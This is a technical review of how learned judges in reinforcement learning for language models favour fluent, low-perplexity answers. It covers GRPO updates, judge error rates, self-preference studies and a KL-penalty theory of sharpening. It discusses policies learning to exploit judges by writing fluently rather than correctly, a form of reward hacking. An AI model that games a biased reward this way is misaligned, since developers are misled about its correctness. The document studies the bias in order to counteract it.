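# Counteracting a learned judge's bias toward fluent answers in reinforcement learning for language models

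## Learned judges, perplexity and group-relative reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts. The model answers a question several times, a scorer grades the answers, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, and each answer sampled from it during training is a rollout. In mathematics and programming, the scorer can be an exact checker, a program that compares the final answer with an answer key or runs the code against tests. For many other tasks, developers use a second model, the judge, as the scorer, and its errors can be systematic. One such error is a fluency preference, which means that the judge gives higher scores to predictable or well-phrased text even when correctness is held fixed. A policy trained on those scores may learn to write fluently rather than correctly. Proposed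 remedies either change how much each rollout counts in the update or correct its score before the update.

### Judges in place of checkers

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, list proofs, partial credit, open-ended answers and most of alignment as work for which no exact checker exists. (Proofs in a formal language such as Lean are an exception, because a computer can check every step.) *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) likewise notes that the recipe that worked for checkable reasoning tasks does not simply carry over to tasks where nobody can check quality directly. In such tasks, a learned judge takes the place of the exact checker. The judge is either a reward model or a prompted language model, and its score serves as the reward or the verdict. Some papers, including *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges*, use "LLM-judge"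 for both, though the two are made in quite different ways.

A reward model is a network that gives an answer a single number. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual construction. Developers take a language model, attach a small layer that turns its final internal state into a number, and train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which somebody preferred. If the preferred answer scores r₁ and the other r₂, the network's predicted probability of that preference is

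P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

and training minimises −log P. A lead of one point corresponds to a probability of 73%, a lead of two points to 88%. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so a score of 3 means little until there is another answer to set beside it. The formula also has no term for correctness. Whatever separates preferred answers from rejected ones in the data can raise the score, and if the annotators leaned toward well-written answers, good writing is part of what the network learns. Some developers build the pairs from correct and incorrect answers instead, which at least puts correctness into the labels.

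A prompted judge is an ordinary language model that receives instructions, a question and one or more answers, and returns a verdict. It needs no preference data. The verdict is a Yes or a No in *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), and a grade or a comparison in other set-ups. The instructions can include warnings about known biases. For example, the prompt that Lambert reproduces from MT-Bench, a benchmark for chat models, instructs the judge to disregard the order of the two answers, their length and the names of the assistants, but it contains no warning about fluent wording.

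Either kind of judge can work with or without a correct solution. A reference-free judge sees only the question and the answer, so it has to work out whether the answer is right, and it is presumably here that a judge is most likely to mistake good wording for correctness. Its scores can still be useful for training. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on the scores of a much larger reference-free judge, after adjusting the judge's probabilities against labelled examples. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% when they trained on the answer key itself. On problems that the small model mostly failed, the same judge was too generous, giving answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct when only 17% were.

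Developers of leading models have both used and avoided learned judges. DeepSeek-R1's developers avoided neural reward models for reasoning because of their cost and because policies learn to exploit them. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, the later DeepSeek-V4 uses a judge that works from written criteria, and Kimi K3 uses one that ranks answers through a tournament of pairwise comparisons. Neither developer has reported whether its judge's scores match the true rate of correct answers.

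### Perplexity

Studies of fluency mostly measure it by perplexity, since anyone with a language model can compute it. A language model goes through a text token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and gives each token a probability in light of the tokens before it. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) gives the standard definition for a text of T tokens, the exponential of the average negative log-probability:

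perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | earlier tokens) )

If a scoring model gives the four tokens of "The total is 12" probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, their negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.69, 0.22 and 1.61. The average is 0.805, which gives a perplexity of 2.24, about the uncertainty of choosing among 2.24 equally likely options at every token. If 12 is the right total but the model gives 17 a probability of 0.6 as the last token, "The total is 17" has a perplexity of 1.70, so the false sentence scores better although both are equally well formed.

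Perplexity averages over tokens, so a mistake in a long answer may barely affect it. In a 500-token solution, one wrong digit with a probability of 0.01 raises the perplexity by less than 1% compared with what it would be if the model had been certain of that digit. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved a stronger result for copying strings of bits. If a Transformer of a common type can copy every prefix of some infinite string with certainty, there must be other strings that it copies wrongly while its perplexity on them approaches 1, the lowest possible value. Their test case compared a string of zeros with the same string with a single one at the end. The theorem concerns choosing between models, not how judges behave, but scoring a page of algebra by perplexity involves the same averaging.

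Perplexity is a doubtful measure even of fluency. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026), one large model rated the fluency of generated texts and a separate model computed their perplexity. The rank correlation between the two was zero. A text that repeated "carrots are carrot" had a perplexity of 4.29, while the well-formed question "What is the sound of the carrot?" had 50.31, because it is short and contains a word the model did not expect. The ratio of distinct words to total words had a correlation of 0.81 with the fluency ratings. This was a hard test for perplexity because many of the texts came from models that had been pushed toward a topic until they repeated themselves. Worked solutions from an ordinary chat model contain much less repetition. But low perplexity can mislead in tidier prose too. In *Please Make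 it Sound like Human* (2026), the human reference text had a perplexity of 23.69 under the older model GPT-2, while rewrites by the model Mistral-7B had 9.03.

Perplexity also depends on which model computes it. *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity* (2025) warns against comparing perplexity scores between models, since a model's training data strongly affects how predictable a text is to it. Macocco and colleagues computed perplexity with an outside model. Tian, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rectify Evaluation Preference*, used the judging model itself, so a low value means that the solution resembles what the judge would have written. A judge that favours such solutions may be favouring familiarity, which includes more than good phrasing.

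### One step of GRPO

Most of the training methods in this area build on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimisation, trains an extra network to estimate the expected reward at each point in an answer. GRPO removes that network and instead compares the rewards of several sampled answers to the same prompt.

A step begins with sampling: the policy answers the same question several times (64 times in *DeepSeekMath*), and the judge or checker gives each rollout a reward. The training code then computes each rollout's advantage, which is how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, in standard deviations:

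A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of five rollouts earn a reward of 1 and the other three earn 0. The mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each rewarded rollout has an advantage of +1.22 and each unrewarded one has an advantage of −0.82. Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage, so a faulty line in an accepted solution is reinforced as strongly as the correct lines around it. If all five rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the question provides no learning signal.

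If one of the two rewarded rollouts in the same group is a well-written wrong answer, the judge's mistake changes all five advantages. An exact checker would have rewarded only the correct rollout, giving a mean reward of 0.2, a standard deviation of 0.4, and advantages of +2.00 for the correct rollout and −0.50 for the other four. The mistake raises the wrong answer's advantage from −0.50 to +1.22, lowers the correct answer's from +2.00 to +1.22, and pushes those of the remaining three rollouts further below zero.

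With graded scores, dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small preferences. If four rollouts score 0.50 and one scores 0.52, the advantages are −0.50 and +2.00, the same as if the scores had been 0 and 1. A slight preference for one phrasing can therefore determine the whole update when the judge finds nothing else to separate the answers. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, and Agnihotri and Kapoor used it to preserve the size of score differences. Lambert points out that this gives less weight to hard questions that only one rollout in the group gets right.

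The update itself raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one, within limits. For each token the code computes the ratio ρ between its probability under the current policy and its probability under the policy that produced the rollout. The objective is the smaller of two quantities,

min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where "clip" cuts the ratio off at the two bounds. With ε at 0.2, a token that had a probability of 0.10 gets no further push upward once it passes 0.12, and no further push downward once it falls below 0.08. The limit applies only to moves in the intended direction. A token in a good answer that has somehow become less likely still gets its full correction.

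Clipping restrains one batch of updates. When the policy samples new rollouts the ratio starts again from 1, so a small push in the same direction, batch after batch, can still carry the model a long way. GRPO has a second restraint against this, a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The code keeps a frozen copy of the model and subtracts from the objective a coefficient β times an estimate of the divergence between the copy and the current policy (the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence). For a single token the estimate is

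q − log q − 1, where q = probability under the frozen copy / probability under the policy

which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. A token that has gone from 0.25 to 0.50 contributes 0.19, and the coefficient of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* turns that into a deduction of about 0.008. Lambert notes that many recipes for reasoning models now switch the penalty off. With an exact checker that may be harmless. With a learned judge it removes the one term that holds the policy back regardless of what the judge rewards.

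### Counting a judge's errors

A judge that accepts or rejects answers can make two kinds of mistake, accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a correct one. The table shows a made-up judge assessing 100 correct and 100 wrong answers.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 90 | 10 |
| Wrong answers | 40 | 60 |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, 0.40 here. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct answers that it rejects, 0.10 here. Tian and colleagues define a balance indicator, BI = FPR − FNR, which is +0.30 for this judge. BI ranges from −1 to +1 and is positive when a judge accepts too much and negative when it rejects too much.

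A BI of zero does not mean that a judge is accurate. A coin toss has a BI of zero because its FPR and FNR are both 0.5. Gupta and Joshi's (2026) survey of faulty checkers, *Checking the Checkers*, uses a companion measure, J = 1 − FPR − FNR, which is the gap between the average reward of a correct answer and that of a wrong one. A coin toss has a J of zero. The judge in the table and a judge that makes 25 mistakes of each kind both have a J of 0.5 and an accuracy of 75%, so only the BI distinguishes them.

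None of these figures shows which wrong answers a judge accepts. A judge that accepts 40 wrong answers at random has the same FPR as one that accepts the 40 most fluent. If both also reject the same number of correct answers, their BI and J are the same too. Gupta and Joshi call an error random if, among answers of equal correctness, it does not depend on the question or the response, and systematic if it depends on some property of the response. A policy can learn to produce that property, but it cannot learn to exploit random errors. A preference for fluency produces systematic errors, and detecting it requires comparing error rates at different levels of perplexity.

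### Where a preference for likely text can sit

In the simplest case, a judge with fixed weights scores another model's answers, and that model, the policy, trains on the scores. The judge's preference for fluent answers enters through the reward, as in the group of five where the well-written wrong answer came out at +1.22. The relevant quantity here is how predictable the policy's answer is to the judge.

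The judge can also be the model in training. Tian and colleagues trained models to criticise solutions to mathematics problems. Each rollout is a critique that ends in a verdict, and the reward depends on whether the verdict agrees with a label fixed beforehand. The bias toward fluent text therefore comes from the judge's sampling rather than from the reward. The judge seldom samples a critique that rejects a predictable solution or accepts a surprising one, and GRPO can reinforce only what the model samples. Their variant, perplexity-aware GRPO, uses the perplexity of the solution under review, which is part of the prompt, to weight the advantages.

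Even with an exact checker and an unbiased reward, the optimiser can favour some answers over others. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) reports that GRPO training rarely reinforced correct solutions to which the policy gave a low probability, a tendency it calls rank bias. This bias depends on the policy's probability for its own answer, not on a judge's perplexity. The finding is surprising because the GRPO objective depends on probability ratios, and a rare answer needs only a small absolute gain to double its probability. The paper suggests that the bias probably comes from the optimiser rather than the objective.

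Real systems can combine these cases. DeepSeek-V4's policy serves as its own judge, and *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO that keeps retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers. A useful control in such systems is to replace the judge's scores with a gold reward, which the experimenter computes from the known correct answer. If the policy still drifts toward likely text, the judge's scores cannot be the whole cause.

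## Scoring studies: do judges rate fluent text higher?

In a scoring study, researchers have a judge score a fixed set of texts and look for patterns in the scores. No policy trains on the scores, so the texts don't change and the researchers can choose them to suit the question. The studies in this section test whether judges score predictable text higher than it deserves. Most find that they do, though the strength of the effect depends heavily on the judge. Work from 2026 has also weakened an earlier claim that this preference explains why judges favour their own answers.

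The main obstacle to measuring this bias is that fluent answers are also more often correct. A model that can solve a problem tends to give the right solution a high probability, and a solver that has lost track of the problem tends to write confused prose. Suppose that 70 of 100 low-perplexity solutions are correct, compared with 40 of 100 high-perplexity ones. A judge that never made a mistake would accept only the correct solutions, so its acceptance rate would be lower for high-perplexity solutions, as a biased judge's would be. A raw correlation between score and perplexity is therefore weak evidence of bias.

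Researchers try to separate fluency from quality by comparing the judge with people who rated the same texts, by matching answers that are equally right or wrong, or by rewording an answer without changing its content. All of these controls are imperfect. People also like good prose, one wrong answer can contain a much more obvious mistake than another, and rewording usually changes length or tone as well as predictability.

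### Human ratings as a baseline

Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, introduced the term likelihood bias for a judge that overrates likely sentences and underrates unlikely ones compared with human raters. They computed two numbers for each text:

likelihood score = log p(text | input, task description)

unfairness score = judge's score − human score

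The bias score is the rank correlation, over a whole dataset, between the judge's error (its score minus the human score) and the text's likelihood. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated to likelihood, and it approaches 1 if the most generous errors fall on the likeliest texts. Before subtracting, the researchers rescaled the judge's and human scores to the same mean and range, so a judge that is generous to every text does not count as biased.

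The study used two tasks for which human raters had scored several qualities separately: turning structured data into English sentences (2,846 texts) and correcting grammatical errors (4,221 texts). GPT-3.5 had a bias score of 0.38 on the sentences written from data and 0.43 on the grammar corrections. Llama2-13B scored 0.17 and 0.21, respectively.

The breakdown by quality matters more for training. When GPT-3.5 rated the fluency of a sentence describing data, its bias score was 0.26. The score was 0.40 when it rated whether the sentence covered all the data, and 0.43 when it rated relevance. Likelihood is reasonable to consider when rating fluency, but it has no bearing on coverage, so a coverage reward that rises with likelihood would reinforce the wrong thing. The pattern is not perfect, since text structure is also a matter of form but had the same bias score as correctness (0.36).

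OpenAI's interface did not supply GPT-3.5's likelihoods, so Ohi and colleagues substituted those of Llama2-13B. The larger bias scores therefore show how GPT-3.5 responded to text that was likely under a different model. The likelihood score also adds up log-probabilities instead of averaging them as perplexity does, so longer sentences nearly always get lower values. Part of the correlation could therefore reflect a preference for short sentences.

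Another result suggests that the correlation reflects real bias. Ohi and colleagues put eight of the most skewed examples into the judge's prompt, along with their human scores. On the data sentences, Llama2-13B's bias score fell from 0.17 to 0.02 and GPT-3.5's from 0.38 to 0.32. The judges' correlation with the human scores rose from 0.40 to 0.46 for Llama2-13B and from 0.48 to 0.58 for GPT-3.5, although only GPT-3.5's gain was statistically significant. If likelihood had been a useful guide to quality, relying on it less should have made the judges less accurate.

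*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025), first released later in 2024, used the same idea to explain self-preference, the tendency of a judge to favour its own answers over equally good ones from other models. The judge isn't told which answer is its own, but that answer is usually more predictable to it, so a preference for predictable text would look like a preference for its own answers.

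The study used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers to a request and vote for the better one. GPT-4 agreed with voters 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges. Three judges had slightly negative differences, meaning they undervalued their own answers.

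To test the explanation, Wataoka and colleagues grouped the answer pairs by their difference in perplexity and compared the judge's choices with the voters' in each group. Four of the six open models in this analysis favored the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than the voters did, as did judges from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, which the researchers added later. They then separated the pairs that included one of the judge's own answers from those that did not. When the perplexity difference was the same, four of the six models made about the same choices for both kinds of pair, so authorship itself seemed to matter little.

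The analysis meant to explain self-preference omits GPT-4, the judge that showed it most strongly, because OpenAI did not provide the token probabilities. The human baseline is also less solid in open-ended conversation than in a task with clear criteria. In one of the published examples, a user asks for a list of blue items. The voters preferred GPT-3.5's plain list, while GPT-4 preferred its own, which opens by explaining that it cannot see the user's surroundings. Neither answer is wrong, so it is hard to call GPT-4's preference an error in the way that misjudging a proof or a sum would be.

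### Matched solutions: the OPS benchmark

Mathematics allows a stricter test because an answer key settles which final answers are correct. Tian and colleagues built the One-to-many Problem-Solution (OPS) benchmark from the test problems in MATH, a widely used mathematics dataset. Three small chat models, Qwen2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, wrote step-by-step solutions to each problem. The researchers checked each final answer against the key, used a much larger model to grade the reasoning steps, and discarded any solution where the model's grade disagreed with the key. They grouped the remaining solutions into triples, with one solution from each model, all to the same problem and with the same final answer. In a wrong triple, for example, all three solutions might end in 17 when the right answer is 12.

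The benchmark contains 630 triples, half correct and half wrong, or 1,890 solutions. Each of the three models judged all of them. The table gives the results as percentages, so a BI of 66.03 corresponds to +0.66.

| Judge | Author of the solutions | Wrong solutions accepted (FPR) | Correct solutions rejected (FNR) | BI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | Qwen2 (itself) | 72.38 | 6.35 | 66.03 |
| Qwen2 | Llama | 51.75 | 17.14 | 34.60 |
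| Qwen2 | Mistral | 33.33 | 30.79 | 2.54 |
| Llama | Llama (itself) | 44.76 | 26.98 | 17.78 |
| Llama | Qwen2 | 43.17 | 26.35 | 16.83 |
| Llama | Mistral | 21.90 | 52.38 | −30.48 |
| Mistral | Mistral (itself) | 91.11 | 5.08 | 86.03 |
| Mistral | Qwen2 | 90.79 | 4.13 | 86.67 |
| Mistral | Llama | 87.94 | 6.67 | 81.27 |

Qwen2 accepted 228 of its own 315 wrong solutions but only 105 of Mistral's 315, even though the problems and the wrong answers were the same. It also rejected 97 of Mistral's correct solutions but only 20 of its own. Both differences raise BI. Qwen2 was less accurate when judging its own solutions (60.6%) than when judging Mistral's (67.9%).

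Tian and colleagues read the table as showing that each judge is more generous to itself. This fits Qwen2 well, but the other two less well. Llama treated Qwen2's solutions almost exactly like its own, and Mistral was marginally more generous to Qwen2 than to itself. Mistral also accepted about nine in ten wrong solutions regardless of which model wrote them, so its accuracy was around 52%, close to chance, and it could show little favouritism. The table could also mean that Mistral's solutions looked odd to the other two judges, while Qwen2's looked acceptable to all three. A preference for predictable text would explain this at least as well as self-preference.

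The paper also tests the link with perplexity directly. For each judge, it computes every solution's perplexity under that judge, sorts the solutions into ten equal groups from most to least predictable, and calculates BI within each group. A straight line fitted to the ten BI values slopes downward for all three judges (p < 0.05 for each). As solutions become less predictable, the judges' mistakes shift from accepting wrong solutions toward rejecting correct ones.

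Low-perplexity groups may well contain more correct solutions, but that alone changes neither the FPR nor the FNR, so BI suits this test. The faultless judge in the example above, which accepted 70 solutions in one group and 40 in the other, would have a BI of zero in both. A downward slope in BI is therefore stronger evidence of a bias toward fluent text than a downward slope in acceptance.

Even when final answers match, however, some mistakes are easier to spot than others. One solution may arrive at 17 through a small arithmetic slip and another through incoherent reasoning, which any competent judge will reject more often. If incoherent solutions also have higher perplexity, the FPR will fall as perplexity rises even if the judge has no bias toward fluent text. The correct solutions provide clearer evidence of bias, because an unusual style is no reason to reject them and the step-grading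 model should already have removed most of those with faulty reasoning. Yet Qwen2 rejected 31% of Mistral's correct solutions and 6% of its own.

The regression is also a limited measure of the effect's size. A line through ten averages can fit closely even when perplexity is a poor guide to individual verdicts, because averaging removes most of the scatter. Pooling the three models' solutions also undoes some of the matching. If Mistral's solutions make up the least predictable groups for the other two judges, the slope partly reflects a difference between Mistral and the rest. Fitting a separate line to each model's solutions would show whether perplexity still matters among texts from the same source. The benchmark does establish that these judges' errors depend on more than the problem and the final answer, and that they vary with perplexity in the direction expected from a preference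 for fluency.

### Self-preference under stricter controls

A judge that cannot solve a problem may vote for its own wrong answer because it is guessing. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They took cases in which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer from another model, and measured the probability that the judge voted for its own. Then they replaced the judge's answer with one from a third model that was also worse than the reference, and measured the probability that the judge voted for the replacement. They counted only the amount by which the first probability exceeded the second as self-preference, because a guessing judge should be equally likely to vote for either inferior answer.

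On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 54.1%. The excess over other models' wrong answers was 20.0 percentage points, though this comes from only 20 questions. Llama-3.2-3B gave its own wrong answers 30.6%, which turned out to be 5.1 points less than it gave to other models' wrong answers. Over 37,448 comparisons that reproduced four earlier studies, the judge's uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that the original method measured, and 10.4% remained. In 44% of the experiments the remaining bias was zero or negative. (The paper's abstract attaches the 89.6% to the results that remain statistically significant, but its introduction and conclusion both support the reading given here.)

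This is a serious problem for the idea that judges recognise and favour their own answers. It is weaker evidence against the idea that judges favour fluent text, because Roytburg and colleagues did not measure perplexity and their control does not remove its influence. The substitute answers came from chat models, so they were presumably fluent too. A judge that accepts any well-written wrong answer would vote for its own answer and the substitute equally often, so the subtraction would count the whole effect as uncertainty. A judge that guesses at random would produce the same result. Distinguishing between these two judges would require substitutes that differ in perplexity.

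The same subtraction applies to the OPS figures, where the wrong answers are identical, not just equally wrong. Qwen2 accepted 72% of its own wrong solutions and an average of 43% of those by the other two models, an excess of 30 points. The excess was 12 points for Llama and 2 for Mistral, and averages over many judges hide differences this large.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, compared answers at similar perplexity. Twelve models wrote answers and then judged one another's, one requirement at a time. In LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, each requirement was a unit test. In IFEval, a set of prompts with precise instructions, each was a rule that a script can check, such as avoiding commas. People wrote the requirements for HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and a majority vote of five large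 models served as the reference.

Their measure is a ratio of false positive rates. It divides the share of a judge's own failed requirements that it marks as passed by the average share it marks as passed for models outside its family. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The most extreme ratio, about 20, was GPT-5's on LiveCodeBench, where it wrongly passed 38% of its own failed tests and 1.9% of those failed by unrelated models.

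A strong programmer's mistakes may be harder to spot. To check this, Pombal and colleagues restricted the comparison between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to the 209 tests that both had failed. GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to pass its own failures. The mistakes may still not have been equally easy to spot, since two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, but guessing is unlikely to explain a ratio that large.

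For the nine judges with public weights, the authors also divided the answers into quartiles by perplexity under the judge. If predictability fully explained self-preference, the ratio should be 1 within a quartile. In the most predictable quartile, it was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.61), 1.03 on HealthBench and 0.94 on IFEval, where the interval included 1. With this control, self-preference was therefore clear in programming, barely present in medicine and not detected in instruction-following. The three less predictable quartiles contain too few of the judges' own answers to be useful.

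A judge's own answers may still be the most predictable ones within a quartile, so perplexity could explain some of the 1.48. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio varied more with whether the judge recognised its own work. It was 1.88 for answers that the judge correctly attributed to itself and 0.72 for those it did not. This conflicts with the finding of Wataoka and colleagues that authorship hardly matters at equal perplexity, although their judges were older and weaker and their texts were open-ended conversations. Both results are consistent with judges favouring predictable text, but they differ on how much of self-preference this explains.

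### Comparisons across languages

Translation is a form of rewriting that changes all the words but should keep the content. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) used 11,478 multiple-choice questions that professional translators had translated into 14 languages. Judges chose between a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and the other in a different language. Most judges tended to favor the English answer whether or not it was correct. Models have seen far more English than any other language, so the researchers asked whether the judges simply preferred text with low perplexity.

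A short answer copied from a multiple-choice test can have high perplexity merely because the model would have phrased it differently. The researchers therefore had the judge answer each question in its own words, used GPT-4.1 to insert the content of the test answer into the judge's phrasing, and computed perplexity over the inserted content alone. For M-Prometheus-14B, a judge built for several languages, the correlation between the difference in log-perplexity and the strength of its preference was only about −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for about 9% to 16% of the variation. Adding the language of the answer to the regression improved the prediction, most of all for low-resource languages such as Yoruba.

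The correlation may be weak partly because of noise, since nobody checked GPT-4.1's merged answers by hand. A more basic problem is that the procedure deliberately removes phrasing from the measurement, leaving only how plausible the judge finds the content. A judge that knows the right answer will find it plausible, so it may be using its knowledge correctly when it picks the lower-perplexity option. The correlation therefore does not isolate a preference for good wording, and it does not measure the same thing as the OPS slopes. It does show that even carefully measured perplexity leaves most of a judge's choices unexplained.

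*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) reports higher scores for answers in languages with less web text, the opposite of what a simple preference for familiar text should produce. Four prompted judges and four reward models scored the same questions and answers in 23 languages. Each judge saw one answer at a time, so none compared English directly with another language. The prompted judges scored answers in languages such as Hindi and Hebrew 0.4 to 0.5 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 5, than the same answers in Italian or French. Among the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's share of web text and its average score was −0.81.

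The result depends on how one measures familiarity. Zhou, Resck and colleagues used summed negative log-likelihood, which measures total surprise over a whole answer. Languages with a higher total received higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But models split text in unfamiliar languages into more tokens, which raises the total. Suppose an English answer has a total of 300 over 100 tokens, while its Hindi translation has a total of 600 over 200 tokens. The total doubles, but the average stays at 3, so the perplexity is the same. In the study's data, the totals varied by a factor of 2.6 between languages, while the averages hardly varied. The translations were therefore about equally predictable as measured by perplexity, so the study does not refute a preference for low perplexity. It does rule out the broader assumption that judges always give higher scores to text that is more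 familiar to them.

Within a single language, the same data show a more familiar pattern. In the two chat categories, the reward models mostly gave lower scores to answers with higher total surprise. However, these comparisons involve different answers to different questions and don't control for correctness or length, so the more predictable answers may simply have been better.

The study also found that the usual way of validating a judge, counting how often it ranks the better of two answers higher, can miss differences in how it scores different languages. The reward model Skywork-LLaMA-8B ranked 93% of English safety pairs and 87% of Ukrainian ones correctly, but with one acceptance threshold for all languages, it accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. The usual check could also miss a preference for fluency when both answers in a test pair are equally fluent.

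### Style, wording and word frequency in reward models

BI does not apply directly to reward models, because they give no verdict of correct or incorrect. Studies of these models instead look at which features of an answer raise its score. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five reward models, including the leader on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. They reported that the reward varies with how closely an answer's wording resembles the output of a particular language model, a bias they call model-style reward sensitivity. Text that resembles a model's output should also have low perplexity under that model, so this finding is closely related to the perplexity effect in prompted judges.

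However, the reward models favoured some models' styles and penalised others, whereas a general preference for predictable text should raise the scores of any fluent style. A policy trained on such scores might drift toward one particular style, which may not be the most fluent. Fein and colleagues also cite earlier work in which reward models ranked answers from their own base model's lineage slightly higher on average. They class style sensitivity as a bias that is hard to remove with simple methods, unlike the preference for a certain length.

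Correlations with style are open to the same objection as correlations with perplexity, since some models write better answers than others. Two rewriting experiments in the same paper keep correctness fixed. In one, a model expanded correct solutions to school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477. An unbiased reward model would score the short and long versions above a wrong solution equally often, but none of the five tested did. The oldest, based on the DeBERTa network, could not distinguish correct from wrong solutions at normal lengths but scored the correct solution higher once it was long. Several newer ones had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise wrong solution above a wordy correct one, probably because their developers had tried to train out a bias toward length.

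In the other experiment, the researchers put the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer. When they added this hedge to the correct answer, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. All five models also preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to a wrong answer with it. The content was the same in each case, so these are clear effects of wording. However, they concern length and confidence, which are different from predictability, since a hedge can be very predictable and still lower the score.

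In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian and colleagues (2025) had reward models score every token in the vocabulary as a complete answer to a prompt that asks for a value judgement. The models overvalued more frequent tokens. An answer of one token has no sentence structure and hardly any style, so this is a bias toward common words rather than fluent prose. It is still relevant to training, because a policy can raise the share of common words in its answers without changing anything else.

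None of these studies rewrote a worked solution to raise or lower its perplexity while keeping every step, the length and the tone the same. That experiment would separate fluency from correctness and from how easy mistakes are to see more directly than matching solutions from different writers does.

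## Theory: what a fluency term in the reward does to the trained model

When a policy trains on a judge's scores, even a slight preference for likely text can add up over thousands of updates. To get some idea of the effect, we can model the reward as quality plus a bonus for likely text and calculate which policy would maximise it. The result describes an idealised policy, so only training experiments can show how judges affect real ones.

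### The best policy under a drift penalty

Suppose that training maximises

expected reward − β × KL divergence from the starting policy

where β is the strength of the drift penalty, as in GRPO. For one question, let p₀(y) be the probability that the starting policy gives to a complete answer y, and r(y) the reward for that answer. The best policy is then

p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Lambert derives this by rearranging the objective into β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between the trained policy and the formula above. Z doesn't depend on the trained policy, so the best policy is the one that brings this divergence to zero, which is the formula itself.

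*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the result to statistical physics and to control theory from the 2000s, and notes that language model researchers largely rediscovered it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the result as Bayes' rule, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

Now let the reward contain a fluency term:

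r(y) = q(y) + b × log p₀(y)

Here q is the quality of the answer and b is the strength of the judge's preference for likely text. Since exp(b log p₀ / β) equals p₀ raised to the power b/β, the best policy becomes

p(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + b/β) × exp(q(y)/β)

The fluency term raises the starting policy to a power greater than 1. In the Bayesian reading, the term counts part of the prior again as if it were new evidence. This effect is called sharpening because it widens the gap between likely and unlikely answers. At b/β = 1, the power is 2, so if two equally good answers start with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, the odds between them rise from 6:1 to 36:1.

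*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2025) uses this formula to explain why chat models repeat the same few jokes. It attributes the bias to the human ratings that reward models learn from. In 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings, people rated the more likely answer as more helpful, and the fitted value of b was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which model supplied the likelihoods. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) covers the extreme case where the log-probability is the entire reward, which gives an exponent of 1 + 1/β.

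### A worked example

In this example, the starting policy answers a question with one wrong answer with probability 0.6 and two right answers, A and B, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, so its accuracy is 0.40. The judge rewards correctness, with exp(q/β) equal to 2 for a right answer and 1 for the wrong one.

Without a fluency term, training doubles the weights of the right answers, A and B. The weights are then 0.6 for the wrong answer, 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B, so accuracy is 0.8/1.4, or 0.57. With b/β = 1, training also squares the starting probabilities before the doubling. The weights are then 0.36 for the wrong answer, 2 × 0.09 for A and 2 × 0.01 for B, so accuracy is 0.20/0.56, or 0.36, which is lower than the 0.4 before training.

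| Policy | Wrong answer | Right answer A | Right answer B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Trained, b/β = 0 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| Trained, b/β = 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| Trained, b/β = 1 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Trained, b/β = 2 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

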